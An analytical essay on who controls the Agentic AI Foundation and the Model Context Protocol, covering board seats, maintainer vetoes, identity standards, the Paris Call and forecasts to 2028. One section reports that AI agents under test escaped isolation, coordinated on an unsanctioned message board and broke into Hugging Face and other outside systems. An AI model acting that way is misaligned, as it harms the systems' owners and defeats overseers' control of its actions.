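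Membership has grown much faster than the board. AAIF had 49 members at launch and 146 by February. EconoTimes' *Agentic AI Foundation Reaches 305 Members as Quarterly Counts Diverge* (2026) gives 247 for August, and the Agentic AI Foundation (2026) reported 305 on 22 October. The eight Platinum companies are less than 3% of members as of that date.

They also fill the technical committee, which sets the requirements for new projects and reviews proposals before the board approves them. David Nalley of AWS, who became the board's chair in February 2026, wrote in *AAIF's First Quarter Success Story* (2026) that the board appointed one committee member from each Platinum company. In July, the Agentic AI Foundation still listed one member from each, with Anthropic as chair and Microsoft as co-chair. By comparison, CNCF's board elects only six of the eleven members of its technical committee.

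Concentration does not necessarily mean capture. The eight companies compete with one another, the committee records its meetings and lets anyone watch, and the Platinum members have not reserved the foundation for their own software. AAIF hosted ten projects by October 2026. Of the four newest, one came from Alibaba, one from Hugging Face (a site where developers share AI models), and two from Platinum members. One of those two, Open Responses, is based on OpenAI's interface for accessing its models, so a donation can also help turn a company's design into a shared standard.

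Smaller members have their greatest influence in the working groups, which cover subjects such as identity, security and agent payments. Any member can take part, and the Agentic AI Foundation's *Working Groups* page lists two Gold members, Cisco and Shopify, as chairs of one group each. The foundation wrote that if a member sees where AI agents need to go, "we want them holding the pen", which fairly describes the drafting. The groups then send their proposals to the board and the technical committee, where the eight companies have nearly all the votes.

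### Outsiders without votes

The Gates Foundation became AAIF's first philanthropic member on 15 September 2026, and its senior adviser on AI strategy, Matt Vasey, joined the board. The Linux Foundation said in *Agentic AI Foundation Welcomes the Gates Foundation* that the charity would bring in the needs of low-income countries and underserved communities. The charity also agreed to sponsor an MCP developer conference in Nairobi.

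AAIF later listed the Gates Foundation as a Gold member. Gold members usually get board seats by election, but the Linux Foundation announced the charity's membership and board seat together without mentioning a vote. Vasey appears to be the only director who doesn't work for a company.

This gives AAIF a voice from outside the industry, and the announcement specified whom it should represent. However, the Gates Foundation mainly wants useful agents to reach more people, which is close to what the companies want. A body that investigates harm to consumers would be more likely to disagree with them. TechIntelPro's *Agentic AI Foundation Expands to 190 Member Organizations* lists one such body, Consumer Reports, among the Associates that joined in spring 2026, but Associates can't vote.

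In Selznick's terms, the Associates are formally co-opted, with a place but no power. The Gates Foundation has some real power, though it holds one vote in about ten. The Global Network Initiative went much further by letting nonprofits choose three of its thirteen voting directors.

### Who decides what goes into MCP

AAIF's board decides on budgets, members and new projects, and leaves technical decisions to the projects. Developers who build on MCP therefore depend more on MCP's own rules than on who sits on AAIF's board.

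Under those rules, two Lead Maintainers can veto any decision, and they appoint and remove the Core Maintainers, who steer the specification. Only the Lead Maintainers may propose changes to the rules, which then need the votes of two-thirds of all Core Maintainers and the approval of LF Projects, the Linux Foundation company to which MCP now legally belongs. The Model Context Protocol governance page compares the Lead Maintainer role to a "Benevolent Dictator for Life", a common name in open source for a founder who makes the final decisions.

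Both Lead Maintainers of MCP work for Anthropic. David Soria Parra co-created the protocol, and Den Delimarsky joined him in the role in April 2026. At least one of the six other Core Maintainers, Paul Carleton, also works for Anthropic, while others work for AWS and OpenAI.

Maintainers hold these posts as individuals, a rule that the Model Context Protocol project adopted partly to "prevent capture by any single organization". If Soria Parra moved to Google, he would keep his veto, and Anthropic couldn't appoint a successor by itself. But the rule doesn't stop one company from employing everyone who has a veto. PyTorch was in a similar position after Meta donated it, when only Meta's employees could give final approval to code.

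Anthropic has given its rivals little reason to complain so far. In January 2026 MCP gained its first official extension, MCP Apps, which lets a tool show a form or a chart inside a conversation. It drew on work by OpenAI and a community project, and both ChatGPT and Claude support it. Nalley wrote that MCP's move to AAIF had made this collaboration possible. OpenAI had announced the joint work the week before AAIF launched, which somewhat weakens that claim. But the two companies presumably knew by then that the move was coming, so Nalley may still be partly right.

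OpenAI had also built MCP into ChatGPT while Anthropic still controlled the protocol. Fear that Anthropic would exploit that control once others depended on MCP evidently did not deter its main rival. Neutral ownership may matter more later, when leaving MCP would be much harder.

MCP's strongest protection is its Apache 2.0 licence, which NATS also uses. Anyone can fork MCP if the maintainers favour one company. The fork would probably need a new name, as Grafana's fork of Cortex did.

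### The same problem in five other places

Much of the risk in MCP concerns identity, which older consortia have worked on for years. Ordinary apps register with a login provider in advance, but an agent may need to connect to a server that its maker has never dealt with. Nalley, citing Carleton, warned that criminals can exploit these connections to trick people into granting access.

MCP's maintainers have pursued one remedy that lets an agent identify itself with a web address, where its maker publishes the details a server needs. The 2005 version of OpenID let people identify themselves in much the same way.

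In October 2025, the OpenID Foundation argued in *Identity Management for Agentic AI* that an agent should carry proof of whose authority it is using, instead of logging in as if it were that person. Otherwise a bank can't tell whether a customer or her agent made a payment. The problem gets harder when the agent passes part of the job to a second agent.

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) maintains OAuth, the access protocol that MCP's security rules build on. Delimarsky brought an OAuth extension into MCP (Model Context Protocol, 2026). The extension ties an access token to one server, so a malicious server can't use it elsewhere. In 2025 the IETF also formed a working group on letting bots sign their requests, so that websites could check who operates each bot.

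A W3C community group has worked on WebMCP, which lets a website offer tools that an agent can call directly instead of reading pages designed for people. Anyone can join a community group without paying dues, but the group can't issue a W3C standard. To become a standard, WebMCP would have to go through a working group, which would bring it under W3C's full patent policy.

The FIDO Alliance began work on agents in 2026, the year OpenAI joined its board. A person normally has to be present to unlock a passkey, but an agent may act while its owner is asleep, so the alliance has to find a way for people to approve in advance what an agent may do.

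The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's standards agency, launched an initiative on agent standards in February 2026. By October it had also joined AAIF, the foundation that hosts the main agent standards, but as an Associate it has no vote there.

Payment protocols are even more scattered. A post on AAIF's blog names four protocols that each cover part of an agent's purchase, from finding a product to paying for it. With so many forums, a company that loses an argument in one can take its proposal to another, as the browser makers did in 2004 when they left W3C's work on HTML.

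### The break-ins and the Paris Call

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a cybersecurity test. METR, a group that evaluates AI models, found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had been communicating on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company then disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models had entered real outside systems during tests. Google's and Meta's models also entered other companies' systems during tests.

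OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are Platinum members of AAIF, and Hugging Face joined at launch as a Silver member. The foundation's members thus included both the companies whose AI systems carried out the break-ins and one of the victims. Yet none of the more than 60 blog posts it listed that autumn mentions the break-ins in its title, though several give practical advice on securing MCP servers. AAIF probably came closest to responding in October, when it admitted Alibaba's OpenSandbox, which runs agents in isolated environments. It presented OpenSandbox as part of a growing collection of software, without linking it to the incidents.

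AAIF broke no promise here. MCP defines how an agent uses tools offered to it, and these agents entered systems without permission. The companies running the tests were responsible for the isolation that failed. But two of those companies had told the public that AAIF would help agents develop in the public interest, and AAIF has working groups on security and on risk. It could easily have acted on that aim by publishing what its members had learned.

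The OpenID Foundation, W3C, the IETF and NIST had all started their work on agents before July, so that work wasn't a response to the break-ins either. The public pressure came from elsewhere, including a lawsuit California filed against OpenAI in November. The suit alleged that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, the Los Angeles Times reported.

Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November 2026. According to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026), the signers promised shared alerts about serious incidents and outside testing "where appropriate". The text sets no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

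The words "where appropriate" let each signer decide when outsiders may test its models, so a company could refuse for years without clearly breaking its word. The promise to share alerts is easier to check, though only later. If a journalist or victim reveals a break-in that a signer hid, that will show the company broke its promise. The Global Network Initiative's commitments are similarly loose, but it sends an assessor to look at the company's files.

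### Five forecasts

These forecasts run to the end of 2028. The percentages are rough judgements based on a small number of cases.

| Forecast | Precedent | Confidence | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCP's specification stays free under an open licence | W3C's patent policy and OpenID's specifications | 95% | A new version that charges a fee or restricts commercial use |
| No company takes back the name of a project it gave to AAIF | NATS | 90% | The donor regains the trademark and uses it for a product of its own |
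| AAIF's Associates still elect no director | The Linux Foundation, whose associates have no vote and whose individual members lost theirs in 2016 | 80% | A board member whom the Associates chose |
| Anthropic employs at least half of MCP's Lead Maintainers | Meta's engineers at PyTorch | 65% | A list of Lead Maintainers on which most work elsewhere |
| AAIF suspends or expels no member over what its agents did | Responsible Care, which expelled nobody in its first decade | 95% | An announcement that it has done so |

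The Agentic AI Foundation's members give up almost nothing by keeping MCP free, since they all sell products that work better when more services support it. Punishing a member would be harder, because the eight Platinum companies would have to judge one of their own or a customer, and at least three of them have had to explain security breaches themselves.

The forecast about names is a little less certain because AAIF has taken on ten projects in under a year, and CNCF found in 2025 that it could not be sure it owned all of its projects' names. AAIF has reduced that risk by creating a "Sandbox" stage for young projects, so it can deal with their governance before it becomes hard to change.

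The Associates have a better chance of gaining a board seat than the Linux Foundation's history suggests, because AAIF has already given one to a charity. Another scandal involving agents could persuade the board to add a second. The Platinum companies would give up little control, since they could add several seats and still have a majority.

The forecast about the Lead Maintainers is the most likely to be wrong. Only two people hold the post, so two resignations or the promotion of several outsiders could refute it. Anthropic might welcome outsiders, to convince others that MCP is neutral. But one maintainer told Osborne that the people who invented a donated project usually go on leading it.

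### Why the record may mislead

Agent protocols are changing much faster than the technologies in the older cases. MCP became the usual way to connect agents to services within about a year of its release, while W3C took 21 months to agree on its patent policy. MCP's July 2026 revision, its largest since launch, removed a feature that many servers had relied on to remember earlier steps in a conversation. The first full version of A2A also broke compatibility with earlier versions.

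Promises have tended to weaken once users had built too much on a technology to leave it. With agents, users might reach that point in three years instead of ten, which would make 2028 late for a forecast rather than early. They might also never become locked in, because a capable agent can operate many services through the screens people use or write its own connector, which gives a protocol's owner less power over its users.

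Forks may also become easier to maintain, because coding agents can do much of the routine work. That would weaken the advantage of whichever company employs the engineers, but not remove it. Agents now write code faster than teams can verify it, according to a post on AAIF's blog, and users would still have to trust whoever checked it.

Governments have also acted earlier on AI than they did on web tracking. No American law required websites to respect Do Not Track while W3C was negotiating it. The Next Web reported that the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose AI models and fine their makers since August 2026. Companies that expect an inspection have a reason to keep the kind of voluntary promises that earlier companies ignored.

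Regulation could also make control of the standards more valuable. Brazil wrote the OpenID Foundation's banking specification into its national rules. If regulators accept compliance with AAIF's specifications as proof that an agent is safe, the eight companies will in effect be drafting part of the law that applies to them, and they will have more reason to keep their seats.

The most important difference from Android is that several strong rivals need MCP. Google could dictate terms to phone makers because it owned the app store. ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Copilot all rely on MCP to reach other companies' services, and none of their makers owns all of those services. If Anthropic changed the protocol to favour itself, Google and OpenAI could continue the old version together, and most server operators would probably follow them. MCP therefore looks more like Kubernetes, which is a good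 reason to expect the promise of neutrality between companies to hold.

The rivalry protects the companies from one another but does much less to protect the people who use their agents. Suppose Ana's agent tells a shop her budget, her address and which competing shops it has tried. The shop gains, and the agent's maker may earn a commission on the sale. All eight Platinum companies could agree on a specification that allows this without breaking any promises to one another.
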